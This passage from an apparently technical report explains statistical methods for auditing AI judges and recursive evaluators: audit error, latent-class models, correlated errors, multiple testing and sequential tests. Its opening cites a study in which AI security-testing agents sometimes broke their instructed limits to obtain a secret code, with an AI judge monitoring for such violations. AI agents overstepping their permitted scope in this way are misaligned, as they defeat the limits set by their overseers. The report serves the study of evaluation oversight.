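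Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to real data in *ScopeBench* and ran into two of its problems. They tested whether AI agents that probe computer systems for security flaws stay within the limits in their instructions. In some runs, the agent submitted a secret code that it could only have obtained by breaking the rules. An AI judge read the records of the other runs and flagged suspected violations. To measure the judge's mistakes, one expert labeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's output. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged runs and found none in the unflagged runs. Weighted to match all the runs under review, these results imply that the judge flagged 9.5% of the runs without violations.

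For one agent, Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged only 9.3% of runs. That is below the false-alarm rate, so the formula gives a negative violation rate. Caldwell and colleagues limited the result to between 0 and 100%, which amounts to treating all 16 of the judge's flags for that agent as false alarms. This is implausible, because 72% of the flags in the audit were justified. The formula can also give a negative rate at a good level of a recursive evaluator, where the disagreement rate may be lower than $f$ by chance.

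Error rates also don't carry over well from one set of items to another. On an earlier set of 100 runs, labeled by majority vote of five people, the same judge had flagged 35% of innocent runs, compared with 9.5% on the later set. If Caldwell and colleagues had used the 35% figure, the corrected rate would have been negative for six of their eight agents.

### Known answers, repeat audits and a third expert

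An organization can measure $s$ and $f$ directly by mixing in items whose correct verdict it already knows. At level 4, it could include some reviews it has checked thoroughly, along with copies that contain a planted error. This can expose mistakes that all the experts share, which comparing the experts with each other cannot reveal.

Suitable test items are hard to find. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and experts who recognize a test item will take more care with it. Natural errors are scarce at a level where evaluation works well. If 6.4% of verdicts are wrong, finding 50 wrong ones takes about 800 items. Even then, an expert panel that catches 45 of the 50 could have a true detection rate between 79% and 96%. Someone also has to establish the right answer. At level 1 it can usually be checked against the pages, but at level 5 the "known" answer may only be another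 expert's opinion.

Repeat audits are easier to arrange. The same expert judges an item again some weeks later without seeing the earlier verdict. Differences between the two verdicts reveal careless mistakes and indecision, and over a longer period they can show that the expert's standards have changed. The resulting error rate is a minimum, because an expert who misunderstands something will probably misunderstand it again, and one who remembers the item will tend to repeat the first answer.

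Repeat audits are most useful alongside double audits. Suppose experts at levels 4 and 5 contradict themselves on 6 of 100 items but contradict each other on 18. Most of the disagreement then comes from consistent differences in how they judge, which clearer instructions may reduce. If they contradicted themselves on 16 items, the cause would more likely be haste or ambiguous items.

In adjudication, a third expert settles the cases on which the first two differ. Unlike the double audit alone, this can show which kind of mistake is more common, missed errors or false objections. In each of the 18 disputed items from levels 4 and 5, one expert accepted the original verdict and the other objected. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the adjudicator should side with the objector in about three cases. The objector will be right in all 18 if experts only miss errors, and in none if they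 only raise false objections.

The adjudicator never sees items on which both experts made the same mistake. If experts err independently 10% of the time, there is only one such item in 100, but there may be many more if their errors are related. Adjudicating only the disputes between the expert and the judge saves money but favors the judge, because it removes every false objection and restores none of the judge's errors that the expert missed. At level 4, a perfect adjudicator working this way would find an error rate of 12.4% instead of 13.8%.

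The adjudicator should decide without knowing who gave which verdict, because an expert's seniority might otherwise influence the decision. If the experts instead resolve disagreements by discussion, each should record a verdict first. When Yang and colleagues had two experts check an automated judge on 800 records, both experts labeled every record independently and blind before forming a consensus.

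### Latent-class models

Latent-class models can also estimate the correct verdicts and each judge's error rates together, using only the judges' overlapping verdicts. They get their name because the correct verdict, or class, is not observed. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979, and researchers now use it for panels of AI judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the model as estimating how common each correct verdict is and how often each judge gives each verdict when a particular one is correct.

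The usual way to fit it starts by taking the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer. It then calculates each judge's error rates from these answers, and revises some of the answers by giving more weight to the judges who appear more reliable. These two steps repeat until the results settle.

The method needs at least three verdicts per item. Three judges can produce eight patterns of yes and no, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. These are enough to solve for the seven unknowns: the share of items for which yes is correct, and two error rates for each judge. Two judges would give only three numbers for five unknowns. A double audit adds two experts' verdicts to the original judge's, so an organization that runs double audits already has just enough verdicts per item. However, 100 items are too few to estimate seven unknowns well.

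In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that error rates can be estimated with only two judges if the items come from two groups. The groups must contain different shares of bad work, but each judge must have the same error rates in both. This gives six numbers for six unknowns. The levels of a recursive evaluator would be a poor choice of groups, because using them would assume that the judges are equally reliable at every level, which is what the audit is supposed to test. Two kinds of report at the same level would be better, provided that they are equally hard to judge.

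These models assume that judges err independently given the correct verdict, which lets them produce a single answer where the earlier calculation gave a range from 11% to 37%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops this assumption for AI models, which share training data and methods, and finds that the verdicts then determine only a range. Independence is doubtful for people too, since a hard item is likely to mislead several of them at once. If it does, a model that assumes independence treats their shared mistake as the correct verdict and counts the one person who got it right as wrong.

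Sorting work into right and wrong causes a further problem, because a review of a finding can be more or less sound, and experts disagree most about borderline cases. *AGORA* (2026) analyzes what happens to the Dawid-Skene model when quality varies continuously. As the data grow, the model's estimates settle on the values that best describe the ratings in terms of separate classes. These values may differ from the true ones, and more audits can't correct the error.

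### Experts who share the judge's mistakes

Related errors can make a failing level look sound. If $x$ is the share of items on which the judge and the expert are both wrong, the disagreement rate is

$$D = a + j - 2x$$

Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of items and the expert on 10%. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 2% and disagree on 26%. If the expert errs only where the judge does, they are both wrong on 10% and disagree on 10%, the same rate as at level 1 in the example. The correction then makes the estimate worse, because subtracting the audit error rate of 10% gives an estimated judge error rate of zero.

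A double audit cannot detect this. If two experts make all the same mistakes, they never disagree, and their estimated error rate is zero. In general, the rate at which two experts disagree only sets a minimum for their average error rate. That minimum is half the disagreement rate, or 4% at the lower levels of the example and 9% at the upper ones.

Shared errors are a particular concern when an organization uses AI models as cheap auditors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labeled the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The nine judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes such dependence to shared training data, model families and later training. Using a different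 kind of AI system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and judges built specifically for making decisions agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found a similar difference between AI and human reviewers of scientific papers. When two AIs reviewed the same paper, 21% of their criticisms overlapped, compared with 3% for two people. This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers share errors, because reviewers can also agree when they are right, but it does mean that a smaller share of the second reviewer's criticisms is new when both reviewers are AIs.

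Human experts can adopt the judge's mistakes when they see its verdict. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people evaluated an AI's answers, knowing that they were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-choice questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban (an invented language), and the AI answered three quarters of them correctly.

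In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The discussion raised their accuracy from about 56% to about 70%, still below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group moved less toward the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, was not statistically significant.

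In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. After this research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Half of the participants received AI-written research questions to guide them, but these did not help. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%.

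A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and scored 73% on average. Their results varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two did better than all 106, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random, and the group was very small, so the comparison is only suggestive.

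Still, the equal averages illustrate why accuracy is not enough to make an auditor useful. If an AI is right 75% of the time, an auditor who is right 73% of the time and errs independently of it will disagree with it on about 38% of questions. An auditor who copies the AI is slightly more accurate but far less useful, because they never disagree with it.

Experts should therefore commit to a verdict before they see the judge's. They can then look at the judge's verdict and note whether they have changed their minds, but only their first verdict should count toward the disagreement rate. Caldwell and colleagues also hid which AI agent had produced each run, so that the expert's opinion of an agent couldn't influence the label.

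In a same-inputs audit, a false critique can mislead both the judge and the expert, even if the expert is blinded. A blinded expert may also guess what the judge decided. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who can predict a model's claim will lean toward it even if nobody tells them what it is.

An organization can measure how much seeing the judge's verdict affects its own experts by adapting a design from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In that experiment, five people labeled each of 200 quotes. Some saw no suggestions, some saw labels that an AI model had suggested, and some also learned that the suggestions came from AI. For an audit, the organization would randomly show some experts the judge's verdict and hide it from others, on the same items. If experts who see the verdict disagree with it 12% of the time and those who don't see it disagree 21% of the time, the effect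 of seeing it is 9 percentage points.

### How much experts agree in practice

Audit error rates of 4% to 10% may be optimistic for difficult work. Before their blind audit, Caldwell and colleagues used 100 runs that five people had labeled for violations. All five agreed on only 68 of the runs. If they erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 7% of the time, but the errors were probably concentrated in the ambiguous cases. The AI judge matched the five people on 67 of the 68 unanimous runs, and eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that at least one person had also marked as a violation.

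Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The five people in Caldwell and colleagues' study reached 0.64. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), computer scientists compared papers written by people with papers written by AI models. Two of them judged each of 15 pairs, and their kappa was only about 0.52. These pairs were not typical, because AI reviewers had strongly favored the AI-written paper in each one. But comparing whole papers is similar to what people do at level 5, and it is hard even for specialists.

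Kim and colleagues cite two larger tests of the same kind, run in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In each, two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed more often overall, because they rejected many of the same papers. A single committee's acceptance would still be a poor standard for judging anyone else's verdict.

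*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that compared AI judges with medical experts. In 13 studies that reported plain agreement, the median was 0.83 and the range was 0.66 to 0.96. These figures mix the AI's errors with the experts'. For yes-or-no verdicts, an agreement of 0.83 means the AI and the experts disagree 17% of the time. If the experts err 10% of the time, independently of the AI, the AI's error rate is about 9%. If they err 4.2% of the time, it is about 14%. Plain agreement can also be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the others. One study in the review reported an agreement of 0.80 but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.59.

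Agreement also depends on whether the judge has to match one expert or the majority. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) describes an AI system that extracts and checks information from medical records. According to Li and colleagues, the system's AI judge had an agreement of 0.83 with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority. If both figures cover the same items, the judge agreed with at least one expert but not the majority on 32% of them.

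The first measure is very lenient. When experts split on a yes-or-no question, any answer matches at least one of them, so the judge can be marked wrong only when the experts are unanimous. The judge therefore looks better the more the experts disagree. In a recursive evaluator, this would make the upper levels look better than they are, because experts probably disagree most there. An organization that uses several experts per item should decide before the first audit whether a verdict counts as disputed when one expert objects, when most do, or only when all do.

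## Finding the first failing level in a finished batch of audits

In the five-level example, experts disagreed with 10 to 12% of the judgments at levels 1 to 3, and with 21% and 23% at levels 4 and 5. Whether level 4 is the first failing level depends on which baseline the organization compares a level with and how far above that baseline it allows the disagreement rate to be. The organization should make both choices before it sees the figures. The tests described here are for a complete batch. An organization that checks the counts every week and stops at the first alarming result needs different tests.

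### Baseline and tolerance

The best baseline is usually the level's own disagreement rate from a period when it was known to work acceptably. Comparing level 4 with its own past removes the effect of differences in difficulty between levels, as long as those differences stay the same. If the evaluator is new and has no such record, the organization can use level 1 as the baseline, since people there judge the pages directly, but any extra difficulty at higher levels will look like failure. Any baseline is itself an estimate. For example, 20 disagreements in 200 audits are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 15%.

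The tolerance should depend on how many wrong verdicts the organization can accept at the top. Suppose it can accept 20% at level 5, and faulty material spoils 80% of the judgments that would otherwise have been right. Each level's own error rate must then stay below about 6.6%, according to the formula for accumulating error. If the normal rate is 5%, the tolerance is only 1.6 percentage points. Even if the experts never erred, an organization would need roughly 1,300 audits at a level to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small rise. With 200 audits per level, it can enforce only a much looser limit. The calculations below use a baseline of 10%, treated as exact, and a tolerance of 5 points, so the limit is a disagreement rate of 15%.

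A level's disagreement rate can differ significantly from the baseline without being too high. With 2,000 audits at each of two levels, rates of 10% and 12% differ significantly, but 12% is within the limit. In a small sample, a high rate may be due to chance. Five disagreements in 20 audits make a rate of 25%, but a level with a true rate of 15% would produce at least that many about one time in six.

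In medical statistics, Peng, Lee and colleagues (2008) include the tolerance in their definition of the minimum effective dose, which is the lowest dose whose average response exceeds that of a zero dose by a clinically significant difference. In AI evaluation, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models become less confident in the right preferences when, for example, a prompt contains typos. It rejects a model only if the loss of confidence is both statistically significant and larger than a preset margin. But it compares the margin with the observed loss, and if the true loss equaled the margin, the observed loss would exceed it about half the time. A stricter test would reject a model only if the data ruled out a true loss at or below the margin.

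### Comparing the levels one at a time

The simplest check is a chi-squared test of whether all five levels could have the same disagreement rate. It compares the five disagreement counts with the 30.8 per level expected at a common rate of 15.4%. The statistic is 22.9. If the rates were equal, a value at least that large would occur in about one in 7,600 batches. So the levels differ, but the test can't show where, because the statistic would be the same if the five rates occurred in any other order.

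Finding the first failing level requires a separate test for each level. The table gives p-values for three hypotheses. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the hypothesis as the observed one, if the hypothesis barely holds.

| Level | Disagreement rate | No worse than level 1 | Not above 15% | Not below 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | 0.99 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.065 |
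| 3 | 12% | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.0012 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.999 |

Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, together have a 23% risk of at least one. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a better method that is hardly more work. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/n$, the second with $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its cutoff.

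The risk of any false alarm is still at most 5%. Suppose that $m$ of the hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects a true one, it has rejected at most $n-m$ others, so the cutoff is at most $0.05/m$. At least one of the $m$ true hypotheses must then have a p-value that small, which happens at most 5% of the time. The bound holds however the tests depend on one another, as Scheer notes in *holm*, the manual page for a software version of the procedure. This matters because every comparison with level 1 uses the same 200 audits. The method also works with unequal sample sizes, which are likely when audits cost more at higher levels.

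The gain is largest when some of the effects are obvious. In Holm's example of ten tests, four have no effect, four have a very large effect and two have a moderate effect. The Bonferroni correction detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, while Holm's method detects both 57% of the time.

In the running example, levels 4 and 5 are both significantly worse than level 1. Testing all five levels against the 15% limit is less conclusive. Level 5's p-value is below its cutoff of 0.01, but level 4's p-value of 0.014 is just above the next cutoff of 0.0125.

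Zang and colleagues test each reward model under ten kinds of disturbance and use a more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This correction suits a search for weaknesses that people will then investigate, but it is less suited to finding the first failing level, because a single false alarm below that level changes the answer.

### Testing in a fixed order

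Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, showed that a sequence of tests needs no correction for multiple testing if the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first test that fails to show what it was meant to show. Each test can then use the full 5%, because a false alarm can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is rejected, and the risk of that is 5%.

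To look for levels above the limit, the organization should start at the top, where accumulated error is likely to be highest. The p-values are 0.0018 for level 5 and 0.014 for level 4, so it concludes that both are above 15%. Testing stops at level 3, where the p-value is 0.90. This procedure therefore detects the excess at level 4, which Holm's method narrowly missed. If the organization had started at the bottom, the test of level 1 would not have shown an excess, and testing would have stopped before reaching level 4.

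Starting at the bottom makes sense if the aim is instead to show that levels are below the limit. Level 1 passes with a p-value of 0.025, but level 2 does not, at 0.065. The audits show neither that levels 2 and 3 exceed the 15% limit nor that they are below it.

In same-inputs audits, a search that starts at the top can miss a fault lower down. If level 4 makes many errors of its own but level 5 does its part well, the first test detects no failure at level 5 and the search ends there. The organization should then test all the levels with Holm's method. From-source audits are less likely to miss the fault because they also count the errors that level 5 inherits.

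### Trends and rising-only fits

A trend test checks whether disagreement tends to rise with level. The Cochran-Armitage test, a standard version for yes-or-no data, gives most weight to the lowest and highest levels. In the example, its z-score is 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The test can detect a gradual rise that no comparison of two neighboring levels would show, but it doesn't identify a failing level.

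The example may not have a break at all. A straight line fitted to the five rates rises by 3.6 points per level, from 8.2% to 22.6%. The line misses the observed rate at level 3 by more than three points, but chance could explain how far the five rates scatter around it.

A rising-only fit, which statisticians call isotonic regression, assumes less. It lets the rate rise by any amount from one level to the next, but never fall. Where a level has a lower rate than the one beneath it, the method pools the two. If levels 2 and 3 had rates of 12% and 11%, both would get 11.5%. The rates in the example already rise at every step, so the fit leaves them unchanged and first exceeds 15% at level 4. The fit gives no margin of error by itself, and its assumption may be wrong. In the school mathematics experiment by Wen and colleagues, error fell at every step from plain answers to third-order critiques,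 so a rising-only fit would replace those four rates with a single average.

### Searching for the best break

If a level starts to fail and spoils what comes after it, there should be one rate below the break and a higher one above. A break search tries every possible split and measures how much better two rates fit than one. For a group $g$ of levels with $D_g$ disagreements in $n_g$ audits, and totals $D$ and $n$ for the whole batch, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

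$$G = 2\sum_g\left[D_g\ln\frac{D_g/n_g}{D/n}+(n_g-D_g)\ln\frac{1-D_g/n_g}{1-D/n}\right]$$

where the sum covers the two groups of levels.

| Break | Rate below | Rate above | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between levels 1 and 2 | 10.0% | 16.8% | 6.1 |
| Between levels 2 and 3 | 10.5% | 18.7% | 12.8 |
| Between levels 3 and 4 | 11.0% | 22.0% | 21.8 |
| Between levels 4 and 5 | 13.5% | 23.0% | 10.2 |

The best split falls between levels 3 and 4. If the organization had chosen this split in advance, any value above 3.8 would have been significant at the 5% level. But the search picked the largest of four values, which exceeds 3.8 by chance more than 5% of the time.

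For the right comparison, a computer generates thousands of batches in which all five levels have a disagreement rate of 15.4%, repeats the search in each, and records the best $G$. The p-value is the share of simulated batches that reach 21.8. For a similar calculation, Zang and colleagues use the slightly more cautious $(c+1)/(B+1)$, where $c$ is the number of the $B$ simulated results that are at least as extreme as the real one. This p-value can never be zero. Dividing the 5% among the four splits gives a cutoff of about 6.2, which is slightly too strict because the splits overlap. The observed 21.8 is far above this cutoff, so the result is clearly significant.

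This rules out a common rate for all the levels, but not a gradual rise. The straight line from 8.2% to 22.6% has a $G$ of about 19 against the same common rate, so it fits nearly as well as the best break. If there is exactly one break, we can say with some confidence that it is between levels 3 and 4, since the next-best split fits much worse. But the audits are only weak evidence that disagreement jumps instead of climbing steadily.

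Audit error could also explain the break. In the example, the experts' error rate is 4.2% at levels 1 to 3 and 10% at levels 4 and 5, so it rises at the same point where the search finds the change. After correction for audit error, the judges' error rate is about 7% below the break and 15% above it. The z-score of that difference is about 2.0 after allowing for uncertainty in the audit error rates, while a split chosen as the best of four needs a z-score of up to 2.5.

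The limit needs the same correction. At the lower levels, a disagreement rate of 15% corresponds to a judge error rate of 11.8%. At the upper levels, where the experts err more often, judges with that error rate would produce 19.4% disagreement. Neither 21% nor 23% is significantly above 19.4%, with p-values of about 0.32 and 0.12. So the raw disagreement rate is too high at level 4, but we can't conclude from these audits that the judges are at fault.

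### How thin audits move the apparent failure upward

Toxicologists have long had a similar problem when they look for a safe dose. They give groups of animals different doses and traditionally report the highest dose without a statistically significant harmful effect, called the *no observed adverse effect level* (NOAEL). A small study often misses an effect that a larger one would detect, so it tends to produce a higher NOAEL and make the chemical look safer.

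*A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump, 1984) illustrates this with rats whose liver fat averaged 15.1 grams without a chemical and 18.4 grams with it. With 100 rats per group, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors and counts as an effect (the paper prints 3.3, apparently a slip). With 25 rats per group, the same difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the dose might pass as harmless. *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* (2018), a review of the field, gives an example where the NOAEL is 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day with 10 animals per group but 50 with 50 animals, although the same fraction of animals is affected at the higher dose in both cases.

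The lowest level that an audit shows to be above its limit behaves in the same way. High levels are expensive to audit, so an organization will be tempted to check fewer items there. Suppose that the audits at levels 1 to 3 stay as they are, while the number at levels 4 and 5 shrinks and the disagreement rates stay almost the same. Testing from the top down against the 15% limit gives:

| Audits at each of levels 4 and 5 | Disagreements at level 4 | Disagreements at level 5 | p-value, level 4 | p-value, level 5 | Lowest level shown to exceed 15% |
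|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42 | 46 | 0.014 | 0.002 | Level 4 |
| 100 | 21 | 23 | 0.066 | 0.022 | Level 5 |
| 50 | 11 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.063 | None |

With fewer audits, the failure seems to start at a higher level, and with fewer still it seems to disappear. If level 4's true disagreement rate is 21%, a single test against the limit detects the excess about 72% of the time with 200 audits, 44% with 100 and 24% with 50. An organization that reports only the lowest level with a significant excess therefore benefits from doing too few audits of its upper levels.

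Crump proposed the *benchmark dose* as a remedy. The toxicologist chooses a small increase in harm, such as 1% or 10%, and fits a curve to the results at all doses. The benchmark dose is a lower confidence limit on the dose that would cause that increase. Larger studies estimate the curve more precisely, so they tend to give a higher benchmark dose, which creates an incentive to run good studies.

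The increase is usually measured as extra risk. If $P(d)$ is the probability of harm at dose $d$, extra risk is

$$\frac{P(d)-P(0)}{1-P(0)}$$

which is the additional harm as a share of the animals that would otherwise have been unaffected. By that measure, a rise from 10% to 15% is an extra risk of 5.6%.

Toxicologists disagree about how far the benchmark dose should replace the NOAEL. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, consider the benchmark dose scientifically more advanced. The Committee on Toxicity, in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), recommends it as a complement to the NOAEL for now. The committee notes that different software can give different results from the same data, and that the NOAEL may be the only workable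 choice when harm appears only at the highest dose. It also notes that a NOAEL is not necessarily a dose without any effect, although people often mistake it for one. One set of studies cited in *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* found that the data at a typical NOAEL could not exclude an extra risk of about 10%.

Fitting a curve is less convincing for levels of evaluation than for doses of a chemical, because a higher level involves a different task rather than more of the same thing, so there is little reason to expect a smooth curve. The straight line fitted to the example reaches 15% just before level 3, which would make level 3 the failing level even though experts disagreed with only 12% of its judgments.

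The more useful lesson from toxicology is to report the uncertainty about where failure begins. An organization can do this by using the two fixed-order tests to give a range of candidate levels. The range starts at the lowest level that the bottom-up tests could not show to be below the limit and ends at the lowest level that the top-down tests showed to be above it. Each set of tests has at most a 5% risk of a false result, so if any level is above the limit, the range contains the first such level at least 90% of the time.

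With 200 audits per level, the range is levels 2 to 4. With 100 audits at the upper levels, it is 2 to 5. With 50, the organization can clear only level 1 and can't show that any level exceeds the limit. Having fewer audits now widens the range instead of making the evaluator look better. To raise the lower end of the range, the organization needs more audits at levels 2 and 3, which it could neither clear nor show to be over the limit.

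### Audits from the same evaluation tree

All these calculations treat the audits as independent, which they often aren't. The judgments behind one evaluation of a research report form a tree, and a false chapter summary can affect several critiques in it. An unusually hard report can cause errors throughout its tree. Toxicologists face the same problem with animals from the same litter, which share a mother and therefore much of their exposure. According to *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling*, classical analyses of such data should compare litters rather than individual pups.

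A common correction uses the *design effect*,

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of audits per tree at a level and $\rho$ is the correlation between two audits from the same tree. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the number of independent audits that would be equally informative. If the 200 audits at a level cover 40 reports, with five audits each, and $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the 200 audits are worth about 91.

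This greatly weakens the conclusions about the limit. The audits still show that level 5 exceeds 15%, but no longer that level 4 does or that level 1 is below it, so all five levels are now candidates. The break is less affected. Its statistic falls from 21.8 to about 9.9, which is still above the cutoff of 6.2, but audit error could still explain the break.

The design effect can be estimated from the audits. With a disagreement rate of 21% and five independent audits per report, the number of disagreements per report should have a variance of about 0.83. If the actual variance is 1.8, the design effect is about 2.2. This estimate is rough with only 40 reports, so spreading the audits over more reports is safer. Taking one audit from each of 200 reports avoids this clustering, although audits by the same expert may still be related.

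It helps to audit the same reports at every level, because a difficult report then raises disagreement at all levels and its effect partly cancels out when levels are compared. The simulation for the break search can account for this by shuffling the level labels within each report instead of generating artificial batches. All the audits from one level of a report stay together, which preserves the differences between reports and the links between neighboring judgments. If the levels are alike, the best break in the real data should look like the best breaks in the shuffled data.

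### What 64 questions can show about critiques of critiques

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a good test case because it measured human accuracy at up to four successive stages against an answer key, which removes most audit error. Each task had 64 questions but more than 64 judgments. In school mathematics, the percentages fit seven plain answers per question, five first-order critiques, three second-order critiques and one third-order critique. For example, the 66.29% accuracy for plain answers matches 297 correct out of 448 (64 × 7), but no whole number out of 64.

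Judgments of the same question are related in the same way as audits from one tree. Treating them all as independent would overstate the evidence, while counting only one judgment per question would understate it. The table gives the z-score for each step in school mathematics, calculated both ways. A z-score of about 2 is significant for a single comparison.

| Step | Accuracy | z-score, one judgment per question | z-score, all judgments independent |
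|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer to first-order critique | 66.3% to 82.5% | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| First-order to second-order critique | 82.5% to 90.6% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Second-order to third-order critique | 90.6% to 93.8% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The data support the first gain, leave the second uncertain and provide almost no evidence for or against the third, a difference of only two questions. Results from the other four tasks, which included reading comprehension and puzzles with figures, are consistent with this. Across all five tasks, the first step raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with a z-score of 3.2 even on the strict count. The second raised it by an average of less than 5 points, with a z-score between 1.4 and 2.0. All the stages used the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise.

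In the experiments where people judged the work of AI models, the results are consistent with one human judgment per question at each stage. There were four runs, one for each combination of two subjects and two models, with three steps in each run. Three of the twelve steps show a significant change under Holm's method, all from answering alone to judging the AI's answers. The largest gain was on an English test for language students, where people scored 34% alone and 67% when they judged answers from the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. The other two gains only just pass their cutoffs and would not pass the stricter Bonferroni cutoff.

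None of the eight later steps comes close to significance. Accuracy fell in some of them, as it would at a failing level, but the largest rise or fall was five questions. With 64 questions per stage, a step would have to change accuracy by about 16 points to be significant, even without any correction. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with 80% probability would take nearly 1,400 questions per stage, if each stage used different questions.

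## Testing for failure as the audits arrive

If level 4 starts to fail in March, the organization will want to know before a batch of audits ends in June, so it will want to check the counts after every audit and act as soon as they look bad. The tests for a finished batch don't allow this, because their p-values are correct only if the organization fixed the number of audits in advance.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

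Suppose level 4 is sound and experts disagree with 12% of its judgments. After each audit, someone tests whether the rate is above 12% and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. Two disagreements in the first three audits are enough for an alarm, as are three in the first seven or four in the first 12. These results have probabilities of 4.0%, 4.2% and 4.6%, but the overall chance of a false alarm grows with repeated testing because any one of them raises an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 4.0% after three audits, 6.4% after seven and 8.6% after 12.

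The risk of a false alarm keeps growing as the tests are repeated. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated it in 1969 for a fair coin tested for bias after every toss. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a Statistics in Seattle blog post that reproduces their table, simulated the tosses and got a false alarm in about 20% of runs by the 70th toss and 26% by the 150th. If five sound levels each had a 26% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 78%. If the tests go on long enough, an alarm is certain. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. *Who Drifted* (2026) found the same problem in the monitoring of AI judges, where a repeated test on recent results raised false alarms in at least two thirds of the streams in which nothing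 had changed.

One remedy is to plan the number of looks at the data and make each test stricter. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson with explaining this to doctors in two tables. Looking at a clinical trial's data ten times raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to nearly 20%, and a cutoff of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. This would suit an organization that reviews its audits once a month for ten months, but not one that wants to be able to stop at any moment or continue indefinitely.

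### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for data that arrive one at a time, originally for quality control in manufacturing, and described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose level 4 now has its own baseline disagreement rate of $p_0 = 12\%$, and the organization wants to detect a rise to $p_1 = 24\%$.

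Each audit changes a running score by the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at 24% than at 12%. A disagreement is twice as likely, so it adds $\ln(0.24/0.12) = 0.693$. An agreement is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.147, because $\ln(0.76/0.88) = -0.147$. After $t$ audits with $D_t$ disagreements, the score is

$$S_t = 0.693\,D_t - 0.147\,(t-D_t)$$

The organization chooses two error rates. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm across all five levels, which leaves $\alpha = 1\%$ for level 4, and a $\beta = 10\%$ risk of missing a real failure. Wald's formulas turn these into two limits:

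$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 4.50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = -2.29$$

The organization raises an alarm when the score reaches 4.50, declares the level sound when it falls to -2.29, and otherwise audits another judgment. In practice nobody has to calculate logarithms, because the limits translate into counts:

| Audits so far | Sound if disagreements are at most | Alarm if disagreements are at least |
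|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 9 |
| 40 | 4 | 13 |
| 80 | 11 | 20 |
| 120 | 18 | 27 |

The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change in score per audit. If the level is failing, the score rises by an average of $0.24 \times 0.693 - 0.76 \times 0.147 = 0.055$ per audit. It ends at 4.50 in 90% of cases and at -2.29 in the other 10%, which averages 3.82, so the test takes about 70 audits on average. If the level is sound, the same calculation gives about 49. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need roughly 125 audits either way. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer audits on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

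Their proof doesn't cover a true rate between the two, where the test takes longest:

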